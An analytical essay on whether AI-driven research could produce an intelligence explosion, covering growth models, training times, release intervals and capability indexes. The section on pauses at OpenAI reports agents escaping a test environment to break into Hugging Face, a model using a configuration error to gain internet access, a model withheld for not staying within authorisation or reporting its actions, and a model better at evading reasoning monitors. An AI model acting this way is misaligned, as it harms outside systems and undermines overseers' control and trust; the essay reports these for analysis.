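Capability can become infinite by a finite date only if the durations of the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains do not. If the durations add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds end before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability on that date is finite. If the gains add up to a finite total, capability never rises by more than that total, however many rounds there are.

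If both conditions hold, capability passes any given level, however high, in some round, and every round ends before the same finite time. So capability passes every level before that time, which is what singular growth means.

Ord points out that greatly exceeding one condition can't make up for failing the other. Bigger gains in each round can't produce a singularity if the rounds don't get shorter fast enough.

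### Three ways for rounds to shorten

Suppose every round takes a year, capability starts at 1, and each round adds the square of the current capability. Capability rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, about 3.3 million. This is faster than exponential growth, because the growth factor rises every year, but capability is finite on every date. A continuous model with the same rule, Ȧ = A², where A is capability, reaches infinity after one year, when the stepwise version has only reached 2.

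The result is the same if rounds get shorter but always take at least some minimum time, even a day. The total time can also grow without limit when the rounds have no minimum length. Suppose the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. The third and fourth rounds together take more than half a year, as do the next four and the eight after those, so the total keeps growing without limit. By the end of year 10, the laboratory would have completed about 12,400 rounds, a large but finite number.

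If each round instead takes half as long as the one before, an infinite number of rounds fits into two years. Capability then grows without limit within those two years, even if each round adds only one point.

| Length of each round | Years for 5 rounds | Years for 10 rounds | Years for 20 rounds | Years for all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one year | 5 | 10 | 20 | Infinite |
| 1/n years for the nth round | 2.28 | 2.93 | 3.60 | Infinite |
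| Half the previous round | 1.94 | 1.998 | 1.999998 | 2 |

In the last row, only a minute of the two years is left after 20 rounds, and all later rounds have to fit into that minute.

According to Ord, the roboticist Hans Moravec had found a similar dividing line for computers that speed up their own development. Rounds of development shorten too slowly for a singularity if the nth generation of machines is n times as fast as the first, but quickly enough if it is n² times as fast.

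Continuous models also allow growth that is faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time, but only under special equations such as Ȧ = A log A. This equation could describe a growing population of AI researchers in which each one becomes slightly more productive as the number of colleagues rises. Ord notes that the futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this form because it avoids infinity. Once rounds have a minimum length, any loop whose gains grow faster than capability itself will produce this kind of growth, without a special equation.

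However, knowing whether growth is singular helps little in predicting how much capability will grow soon. Ord compares two extreme processes. In one, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies the current capability, A, by 2^A. In the other, the nth round takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, and adds only 1/n to capability. Only the second is singular. But if both start at 1, the first reaches a number with 620 digits in its fourth round, just over two years in. By then the second has reached about 3, and its singularity is about a century away.

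### Solomonoff's four years

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) expected a general theory of problem solving in AI between 1986 and 2035, and self-improving AI five to ten years later. Ord recounts Solomonoff's example of what could happen if each round of AI development took less time than the last.

Computing speeds had been doubling at regular intervals, a version of Moore's law. Suppose AI takes over the research behind these doublings and runs on the computers it improves. Each time speeds double, the AI does research twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long.

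| Doubling | Time it takes | Time since the start | Speed relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 years | 2 |
| 2nd | 1 year | 3 years | 4 |
| 3rd | 6 months | 3.5 years | 8 |
| 4th | 3 months | 3.75 years | 16 |
| 10th | About 1.4 days | 1.4 days short of 4 years | 1,024 |

All the doublings fit into four years, and each one doubles the speed, so both conditions of the theorem hold.

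Ord calls this a toy model and lists what it leaves out. Sustaining Moore's law has taken more and more researchers and money, physics limits chip speed, and each new generation of chips takes time to manufacture. Manufacturing time alone would remove the singularity. If no doubling could take less than three months, speed would be 32 times its starting level after four years and would then multiply by 16 every year, which is very fast but only exponential.

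### Generation time and doubling time

In Solomonoff's example, one round of the loop is one doubling. In general, the two differ, and the doubling time is

doubling time = generation time / log₂(growth factor in that round).

A loop that takes a year and quadruples capability has the same doubling time, six months, as one that takes six months and doubles it. But doubling time can shrink towards zero while generation time stays the same. In the example with yearly rounds and squared gains, the doubling time falls from 12 months in the first round to 7.6, 4.3, 2.2 and 1.1 months in the fifth. Someone tracking only the doubling time might conclude that a singularity was near, even though each round still takes a year.

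Eth and Davidson use a simple model that shows what can go wrong. In it, AI researchers write papers, and enough papers make AI twice as efficient, so the same chips can run twice as many researchers. The first doubling takes two months. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the next ones take 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months.

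At that rate, the eleventh doubling takes about three and a half days. The laboratory can keep up that pace only if it can use each improvement almost immediately. If it first has to spend a month training a new model, later improvements will accumulate while the researchers are still running on the old one.

A rising growth rate doesn't prove that growth is singular, meaning that it would reach infinity at a finite date. Ord gives the example of a measure of intelligence that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, the measure would grow about 310-fold in a year but remain finite on every date. He therefore suggests that governments might require frontier labs to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for later reinforcement learning.

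### An invented twelve-month cycle

AI's share of the research affects only part of the generation time. Suppose a laboratory needs nine months of research to develop a new model, followed by three months of training and testing that nobody can shorten. Suppose also, as in the earlier calculations with Amdahl's law, that AI does its share of the research 10 times as fast as people would.

| AI's share of the research | Months of research | Months for the whole cycle | Part of the cycle spent on training and testing |
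|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 12 | 25% |
| 26% | 6.9 | 9.9 | 30% |
| 50% | 5.0 | 8.0 | 38% |
| 80% | 2.5 | 5.5 | 54% |
| 90% | 1.7 | 4.7 | 64% |
| 99% | 1.0 | 4.0 | 75% |
| Research takes no time | 0 | 3 | 100% |

At a share of 80%, research goes 3.6 times as fast and the cycle falls to 5.5 months. At 90%, it goes 5.3 times as fast and the cycle falls to 4.7 months. Moving from 80% to 90% makes research almost one and a half times as fast but shortens the cycle by only 15%. The cycle would take at least three months even if research were instant.

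If each model is twice as efficient as the one before, efficiency at first doubles every year. It grows 4.5-fold a year once the share reaches 80%, and 5.8-fold at 90%. If research were instant, efficiency would grow 16-fold a year. Growth is faster than exponential while the cycle is getting shorter, and becomes exponential again when the cycle reaches its minimum.

Ord finds a path like this quite plausible. Progress would shift from an exponential at human speed to a much steeper one at machine speed, then eventually level off as AI approached some limit. In the invented example, the second exponential lasts only if research stays nearly instant. If ideas became much harder to find, the research part of the cycle could get longer again.

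Laboratories can also work on the next model while the current one trains. This lets them release models more often, but a model still can't help with research until it has finished training. For example, a laboratory could develop two lines of models in parallel, each with a 5.5-month cycle, and release a model every 2.75 months. Estimating the generation time from the time between releases would then give half the true figure.

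### Can training get faster?

The invented three months are close to the time Tom Davidson gave for training a top model in March 2025, in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Eth and Davidson point out that laboratories choose how long to train, weighing the value of finishing sooner against the cost of chips and how fast that cost is falling. If progress were very fast, a model would soon be out of date, so laboratories would probably choose shorter runs.

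Better algorithms would help laboratories shorten training runs. In an example from Eth and Davidson, training takes two months and algorithms become 30 times as efficient. The laboratory could use a factor of three from that gain to shorten the run to about 20 days, and the remaining factor of ten to train a more powerful model.

Using some of the software gains to shorten training slows the acceleration, but perhaps not by much. Davidson's rough median estimate is that, once AI does all the research, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. To keep up, training must also become twice as fast, which uses up one more doubling. The pace then doubles after six software doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. If the loop were strong enough to double the pace after a single software doubling, retraining would raise that to two, and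 acceleration would take about twice as long.

Davidson also ran simulations of a sudden switch to full automation, after which algorithms at first double in efficiency roughly every month. The delays in these simulations are much longer, measured as the time until software becomes infinite in the model.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Months without retraining | Months with retraining, if runs start at 30 days | Months with retraining, if runs start at 100 days |
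|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The delays are longer because training runs still take 30 or 100 days when the acceleration begins. The 20% estimate assumes that laboratories have already been shortening their runs as research sped up. If automation arrives gradually, as it has so far, the shorter delay seems more likely. But a laboratory that has used all its efficiency gains to train bigger models would still have long runs when the last research tasks were automated.

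Both calculations let training time fall towards zero. Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to do this, and there are good reasons to agree. Training consists of many small updates, each starting from the result of the one before, so extra chips speed it up only to a point. Reinforcement learning on a task that takes an agent a day needs at least a day to show whether an attempt succeeded. Tests of how a model behaves over a week take at least a week, and people may want time to study the results. A company could skip some of those tests, so the minimum time for testing depends on policy as well as technology.

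Training data may also take longer to produce. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that once AI is better than human experts, it can no longer learn from their work and will have to create higher-quality data from scratch. According to the article, this would probably slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it.

### Improving AI without a new model

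A laboratory can avoid the wait by improving the model it already has. It can make small changes with a short round of extra training, or improve the scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and instructions and lets it work in several steps. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which single improvements of this kind often raised a model's performance in a particular area as much as using five times the training compute would have. A few were equivalent to using 100 times the compute.

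Ord estimates that one round of these loops takes anywhere from seconds for scaffolding to months for the main training run and decades for a new way of making chips. But he expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes. Suppose the best possible scaffolding would make a given model three times as productive, and each week's redesign closes half the remaining gap. After four weeks the model is 2.9 times as productive, and redesigns over the rest of the year add almost nothing.

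Scaffolding could meet the theorem's first condition because its rounds can be very short, but it fails the second because its gains have a limit. Training new models may offer much larger gains, but it probably fails the first condition because each round takes weeks or months. To get singular growth, a laboratory would need a loop that kept getting shorter and never ran out of improvements.

### How big could a burst be?

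Growth can be dangerous without being singular. Ord gives the example of a constant tenfold speed-up, which would produce ten years of progress at the human pace every year.

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated how much progress software alone could bring. They imagined a company that replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, while its supply of chips stays fixed. They assumed that software would then improve between 2 and 32 times as fast as in recent years, with a median of 8. They thought there was a 60% chance that the pace would keep rising after this jump, at least at first. They also assumed that software would reach its limits after another 6 to 16 years' worth of AI progress at recent rates.

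Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to compute, so three years of AI progress from software alone takes six years' worth of software progress. They ran many simulations with different values for their assumptions. The table compares their results with what would happen if the pace jumped once, by an amount within their assumed range of initial speed-ups, and then stayed constant.

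| Burst of AI progress | Probability in the simulations | Probability with a constant pace after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years in one year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years in one year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years in four months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years in four months | 12% | 0% |

Over a full year, the feedback loop hardly changes the probabilities, presumably because the simulations in which progress speeds up are offset by those in which it slows down. The one-year results therefore depend mostly on the size of the initial jump. Acceleration matters much more for the shorter bursts, where it doubles one probability, and without it the other would be zero.

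The evidence for the size of the jump is thin. Answers from a survey of five AI researchers imply that software would improve about 10 times as fast, and a simple economic model gives 15 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median, partly because less capable AI may already have found the easiest improvements by then. They say readers should trust at most one significant figure of their results.

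The limits on software are even harder to estimate. Davidson and Houlden start from a guess that training the first AI able to do all the research will take about 10,000 times as much computation as a person uses in a lifetime of learning. They then add possible gains beyond human learning, such as better data and learning algorithms free of the brain's physical constraints. The total is between 6 and 16 factors of ten, though they admit this involves a lot of guesswork.

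Adding retraining to the simulations left the chance of three years of progress in one year at 57%. The simulations account for retraining by using one extra software doubling to shorten training, so this version has no minimum training time either. They also assume that nobody pauses to understand the new systems or check that they are safe.

A minimum generation time wouldn't necessarily prevent such a burst. In the invented cycle with instant research, a laboratory still finishes four models a year. Fitting three years of progress into one would require each model to improve on the last by as much as AI now improves in nine months. Fitting in ten years of progress would require each model to improve by two and a half years' worth. Ord warns that jumps that large would deprive society of the chance to learn from the harm done by AI systems of intermediate power.

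## Is the time between successive systems getting shorter?

Three lengths of time matter here, and one can change without the others. The release interval is the time from one launch to the next. Development time is how long a laboratory takes to build a system from start to finish, and it comes closest to the generation time in Ord's argument. The time for a fixed gain in capability is how long AI takes to improve by, say, ten points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Laboratories announce release dates but rarely say when they began a model, and outsiders have to estimate capability from tests.

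### Release dates

The table lists OpenAI's leading models since December 2024, with ECI scores for five of them. The scores for o1 and o3 come from Epoch AI, and the two newest come from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. According to the website Globaia, Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

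| Model | Release | Days since the previous one | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | – | 142.7 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 120 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 113 | 150 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 126 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 84 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 77 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 | 166 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 75 | – |

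The three intervals that ended in 2025 averaged 120 days, and the five that ended in 2026 averaged 68. The intervals had stopped getting shorter by spring 2026 and have since varied without a clear trend.

These averages depend on which launches count. The table leaves out GPT-5.1, an update from 12 November 2025. Including it splits the 126-day gap before GPT-5.2 into gaps of 97 and 29 days, and lowers the average for 2025 to 90 days. Counting smaller models changes the averages even more. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI also launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna (22 September), GPT-6.1 Sol (29 September) and GPT-6.1 Terra (26 October), so there was a launch every 19 days on average.

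The time between Anthropic's releases has hardly changed over the past year. The next table lists its top models, starting with Claude Opus 4.5, which *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (Anthropic, 2025) presents as the company's new flagship.

| Model | Release | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 61 |
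| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | 63 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 84 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 69 |

The average interval between releases is 70 days, and the longest came in the summer of 2026. Mythos Preview is included, although it was not a public release. Replacing it with Opus 4.7, which followed nine days later, would lengthen the interval before it from 61 to 70 days and shorten the one after it from 63 to 54. Fable and Mythos count as one release because they are the same model with two levels of safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, 2026).

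### What a short interval can mean

A laboratory can release models more often by making each release a smaller improvement. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments, at less than a third of the cost. Much of that improvement was in cost. A cheaper model can help research because the same chips can run more copies of it, but the lower cost doesn't enable it to do work that the older model couldn't.

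Anthropic's latest improvement looks larger, at least on some tests. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on the coding test FrontierSWE v2, compared with 56.3% for Fable 5.1. On a test with a simulated two-armed robot, the score rose from 27.6% to 64.9%.

Many launches also come from product lines that run side by side. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, the company trained these models with methods similar to Astra's to bring the same advances to faster and cheaper models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) reports performance close to Opus 4.8's at lower prices. Launches like these spread an advance the company has already made, without adding another round to the loop in which each system helps build the next.

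If a laboratory develops its leading models in parallel, it could launch them 70 days apart whether each took seven months or fourteen to develop.

The release date also doesn't show when a model starts to help with its successor. Anthropic's charts of its own coding work mark internal access to Mythos Preview separately from the model's launch. If a laboratory used to keep each new model to itself for two months and now does so for two weeks, the public gets the model six weeks sooner, even though the laboratory's researchers get it no earlier than before.

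Companies also choose launch dates for commercial reasons, and one that is about to sell shares while its rivals release new models has good reason to launch whatever is ready. Anthropic introduced Fable 5.2 on 9 November and began the roadshow for its share offering the next day, according to Anthropic's *Announcements*. CNA's *Anthropic unveils new Fable, Mythos models as competition heats up* links the launch to the coming offering and to the pace of releases at OpenAI, Google and Meta. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that the new model overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a scorecard both companies cite. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later.

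### The time for a fixed gain

Measuring capability avoids most of these problems, because splitting one large step into three small ones doesn't change the total gain. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year after it. At those rates, a ten-point gain used to take about 15 months and now takes about eight. Epoch AI warns that its scores for models from before 2023 are very uncertain, so the earlier rate is less reliable than the later one.

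Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen at a roughly steady 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers. Models without this ability improved by only 6 points a year.

OpenAI's releases fit the same line. From o1 to GPT-6 Astra, its score rose by 23 points in 625 days, or just under 14 points a year. The interval between the company's releases fell from about 120 days to 68 while the pace of improvement hardly changed, so the average release must have added less. At 14 points a year, the score rises 4.6 points in 120 days and 2.6 points in 68.

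The index is too imprecise to show a change of pace over shorter periods. Scores rose 4 points in the 56 days between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, a rate of 26 points a year. But Epoch AI's 90% range for o1's score is 140.9 to 143.7, and earlier scores can move by a few points whenever Epoch AI recalculates the index.

A higher score may also bring less practical benefit than it seems to. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead the ECI.

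### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon measures a model's capability in hours of skilled human work instead of points. The tasks are mostly in software. A model's 50% horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. Its 80% horizon is shorter because it requires a higher success rate.

Anthropic says the length of tasks that AI models can complete has been doubling about every four months, whereas it used to double every seven. Its examples are four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. Those three examples give a doubling about every three months, so the estimate depends on which models are included. Epoch AI finds a smaller change, with growth in task length becoming 40% faster in October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months.

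The same progress can appear as a steady doubling of the task horizon and as a straight line on the ECI. Naam cites Epoch AI's rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, close to Anthropic's figure.

The newest horizon estimates are unreliable because METR has too few long tasks. Its estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview is at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. If a model still succeeds at 70% of the longest tasks, its horizon is longer than those tasks, and the estimate depends on the shape of the curve that METR fits to the results.

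Estimating the horizon from the ECI instead introduces the index's errors. Naam calculates 80% horizons of about 4 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Lee's scores for the two models are four points apart, and by the same rule that gap would raise the horizon from 4 hours to only 7. A shift of three or four points in the index is enough to explain the difference between 7 and 11 hours, and Epoch AI's recalculations can produce shifts of about that size.

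### Did Mythos Preview pack months into weeks?

The strongest claim that progress has sped up again comes from Anthropic's data on Mythos Preview. The company calculated ECI scores for its own models from both internal and public tests, so the scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. For years its models' scores had risen in a straight line, but Mythos Preview scored well above that line. It gained about 8 to 11 points over Opus 4.6, depending on how one reads the data. At the earlier pace, that gain would have taken six to nine months, but Anthropic announced the two models two months apart.

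Anthropic also calculated how much steeper the line had become, which depends on where the steeper part begins. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (a factor of 1.9) if it begins at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 (a factor of 4.3) if it begins at Opus 4.6. A later starting point leaves fewer models to fit the new line to, so one strong model has more influence on it.

The two months are also the time between releases, and Anthropic didn't build Mythos Preview from scratch in the 61 days after it launched Opus 4.6. The larger model may have been in development for much longer, alongside the Opus line. If so, the jump partly reflects when the company chose to announce each model.

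In the model's system card, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, and said it had interviewed the people involved to confirm that AI models had not helped them significantly. It conceded that this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the research was commercially sensitive. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspected that larger or better pretraining explained much of the jump. Anthropic said it didn't know whether the faster trend would continue.

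Later scores suggest that it didn't, at least for the industry as a whole. Opus 4.7's score returned to the earlier trend line, but it came out nine days after Mythos Preview, too soon for Mythos Preview to have helped much with it. The September scores are better evidence. If the frontier had kept rising 14 points a year from GPT-5's 150, it would have reached 165 by early September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 166, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164.

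In its November assessment, by contrast, METR found that Anthropic's own pace had nearly doubled, mostly because of AI. One company can speed up without the frontier doing so, because the frontier is whichever company's model is best at the time. METR's explanation for the speedup is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview. They could both be right if most of AI's contribution came after April, but METR's redacted report doesn't show whether it did.

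### Other reasons for faster progress

The clearest acceleration in the ECI happened before AI did much of the work of building new systems. When its rate of increase nearly doubled in 2024, Claude was writing at most a few percent of Anthropic's code. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. Researchers developed these new methods with far less help from AI than researchers have now.

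More compute can also shorten the time a given gain takes. Cunningham and colleagues assume that each doubling of compute adds 4.5 ECI points. At that rate, a laboratory with no new ideas could match the step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra by training on twice as much compute. Laboratories have also been hiring fast, and they can raise very large sums for chips. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

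Between early 2025 and September 2026, AI went from writing almost none of Anthropic's code to writing most of it, while the ECI frontier kept rising at about the same rate. AI's help may make little difference to progress, as sceptics can argue. It could also have offset a slowdown, if new ideas were getting harder to find or compute was growing more slowly. We would need better data on what laboratories put into research to tell which explanation is right.

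### Pauses at OpenAI

Development can also take longer because a company pauses it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

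In September a model in training exploited a configuration error and got limited internet access, which it used to reach another company's chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, then resumed both training and internal inference of its frontier models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. For those 11 days OpenAI had interrupted the loop in two ways, by halting work on the next models and by restricting its researchers' use of the current ones.

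Release dates gave no hint of this. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna two days into the pause and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research environments. A few services had kept outside connections for tasks such as logging, and the agents found weaknesses in almost all of them. The company has since trained its frontier models without internet access, as Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports, and plans to continue until it considers its safeguards adequate. This could slow some kinds of training, since a model can't practise on live websites.

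OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the model was due in October. OpenAI told the press that the model fell short on staying within what it was authorised to do and on telling users what it had done. An October launch would have come 28 to 58 days after GPT-6 Astra, but customers instead waited 75 days, until GPT-6.2 Astra.

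The pauses lasted about 25 days in total. Even if all improvement had stopped for that long, the loss, at 14 points a year, would have been about one ECI point, too little for the index to detect.

Later delays could be longer. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, is OpenAI's first public model to meet the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement, according to the system card quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In some tests it was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, and it showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. If both trends continue, OpenAI will need more time to establish that a model is safe to release, or to use in its own research, just as the models become more useful for building their successors.

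## What would justify calling it an intelligence explosion?

METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had improved nearly twice as fast since October 2025 as they had before, mostly because of AI. Whether that marks the start of an intelligence explosion depends on how strictly one defines the term, and on an argument with several steps, any of which could be wrong even if the others are right.

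### The argument in premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. AI does a growing share of the work on each successor.
2. Each successor arrives sooner than the one before.
3. The gain from one system to the next does not shrink enough to cancel the shorter wait.
4. Capability therefore escalates through AI's own work.

Good inferred the explosion directly from a machine that can design machines. The three-premise version uses quantities that a laboratory could measure, but all three premises could be true even if extra chips and staff, rather than AI, made successors arrive sooner. The argument therefore also requires the premise that AI's work caused the speed-up. METR attributed perhaps 80% of Anthropic's speed-up to AI, which supports that premise for one company over one year.

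To sustain an intelligence explosion, AI's share of the research has to be large enough, but it doesn't have to keep growing. If the share stops growing while successors keep arriving sooner and bringing the same gains, capability still accelerates. Whether AI can sustain that acceleration depends on the level at which its share stopped. In the growth equation used earlier, with r = 2, a constant share of 75% is enough to make each doubling of efficiency faster than the last. An explosion could also continue after AI had taken over all the research, when its share could no longer rise. If the share stopped at a low level, the acceleration would have to come from something else, such as spending on chips, and would last only as long as that did.

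Capability can still escalate if the time between successors stops shrinking, as long as each successor improves on its predecessor by a larger factor than in the previous round, as in the earlier example with one round a year and squared gains. Ord's theorem only rules out infinite capability by a fixed date. But if each yearly model improves on the last by the same factor, growth stays exponential.

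Building successors faster does not speed up capability growth if the gain from each one shrinks at least as quickly as the time needed to build it. Suppose a laboratory takes 12 months to build a successor that adds 10 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and each later successor takes 20% less time. If the gain also falls by 20% each time, the next two successors take 9.6 and 7.7 months and add 8 and 6.4 points, so capability keeps rising by 10 points a year. If the gain falls by 30% each time, the pace drops to 8.8 and then 7.7 points a year. OpenAI's releases since 2025 look like the first case, because they came closer together while its scores kept rising at about the same pace.

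### What each combination would look like from outside

Outsiders know when models come out, how they score, and whatever laboratories choose to publish about AI's share.

| AI's share | Time between systems | What an outsider would see | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Shrinking | More reported automation and more frequent launches | Smaller releases, or more chips |
| Rising | Constant | More reported automation, with launches as far apart as before | AI does work that nobody needed, or people still set the pace |
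| Flat | Shrinking | More frequent launches, with no change in reported automation | Shorter training runs, or commercial timing |
| Flat | Constant | Regular launches and no news about automation | Ordinary progress, or a loop that AI already runs alone |

At Anthropic, AI seems to be doing a growing share of the work while the time to develop each new model stays constant. Claude leads far more of the company's research than it did in February 2026, but Anthropic has continued to release its top models about 70 days apart. At OpenAI, use of AI rose and launches got closer together until spring 2026, when the intervals stopped shrinking. But these are intervals between releases, and development time at either company could have changed differently.

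Release dates can't show whether AI or a bigger budget is making new systems arrive sooner, so telling the two apart requires information from inside a laboratory.

Progress could also be at its fastest when AI's share of the research and the interval between systems are both constant. Once AI did all the research, its share would stay at 100%, and if training had a minimum length, the interval would stop shrinking too. In the hypothetical cycle from the section on generation time, a laboratory with instant research releases a model every three months, and efficiency grows 16-fold a year. The size of the gain per system therefore matters at least as much as the share or the interval.

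### Where writers set the bar

Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. They distinguish this from self-sustaining acceleration, which requires only that the growth rate keep rising while human labour and compute stay fixed. They also distinguish it from automatability, which means that AI could make technological improvements as well as human researchers at the same cost. A laboratory could reach that point and still employ people, for example because regulation required it.

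A less demanding mathematical definition requires growth to outpace every exponential, but not to reach infinity by a fixed date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord argues that this kind of explosive growth is the more likely one once we account for the time each round takes.

The practical bar in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. The paper's co-authors include Tom Davidson, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark.

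Naam sorts self-improvement into five types. Type 1 is AI that makes human researchers more productive. In Types 2 to 4, AI becomes more autonomous but still faces diminishing returns. Type 5 is a runaway loop to superintelligence, and this loop requires accelerating returns. He sees real progress on Types 1 and 2 and expects autonomous self-improvement to arrive eventually, but he doubts that it will become a runaway loop without a major conceptual breakthrough.

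A process can meet the strictest mathematical definition of an intelligence explosion and still accelerate too slowly for anyone to notice. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, explosive dynamics may take many decades to show in output when feedback is only just strong enough. In the growth equation with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, for example, the threshold is an AI share of 50%. If the share is 51% and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year, each doubling takes about 0.4% less time than the last, and efficiency reaches infinity in the model after about 240 years. After ten years it has grown about 1,170-fold, compared with 1,024-fold if every doubling had taken a year, and no existing measurement could detect that difference.

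The next table compares this case with three other invented ones.

| Invented case | Infinite by a fixed date | Faster than exponential | Years of progress in months | Naam's Type 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share stays at 51%, just above the threshold | Yes | Yes | Not for about two centuries | Not for about two centuries |
| The pace jumps tenfold and then stays constant | No | No | Yes | No |
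| One model a year, with squared gains | No | Yes | Yes, by the fourth year | Probably |
| AI does all the research at the pace people used to | No | No | No | No |

Real progress can also meet one bar but not another. If Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before, three years of progress at the old pace now takes about 19 months, which falls well short of compressing years into months. The growth rate did rise, so growth was faster than exponential over that period, but one rise isn't enough to tell whether the rate will keep rising.

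The most useful bar for anyone deciding whether to act is years of progress in months, because observers can check it with limited data. But they have to specify the old pace, the measure of progress and how they know that AI caused the change.

### The choice of measure

Ord uses chess to show how much depends on the measure. A player's Elo rating is the logarithm of an underlying strength, which determines the odds of winning. If a program gains 50 Elo points every year, its rating grows linearly, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a third each year. Both descriptions are correct, so two people could agree on every game the program has played and still disagree about whether its progress was exponential.

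Some measures can reach infinity after only a small improvement in the AI. One is the average number of tasks an AI completes between failures. An AI that succeeds 99% of the time fails on average once in 100 tasks, and at 99.9% it fails once in 1,000. At 100% it never fails, so the measure is infinite, although the success rate has risen only one percentage point from 99%. Ord thinks METR's time horizon is somewhat similar. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the benchmark, but the AI might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning from experience.

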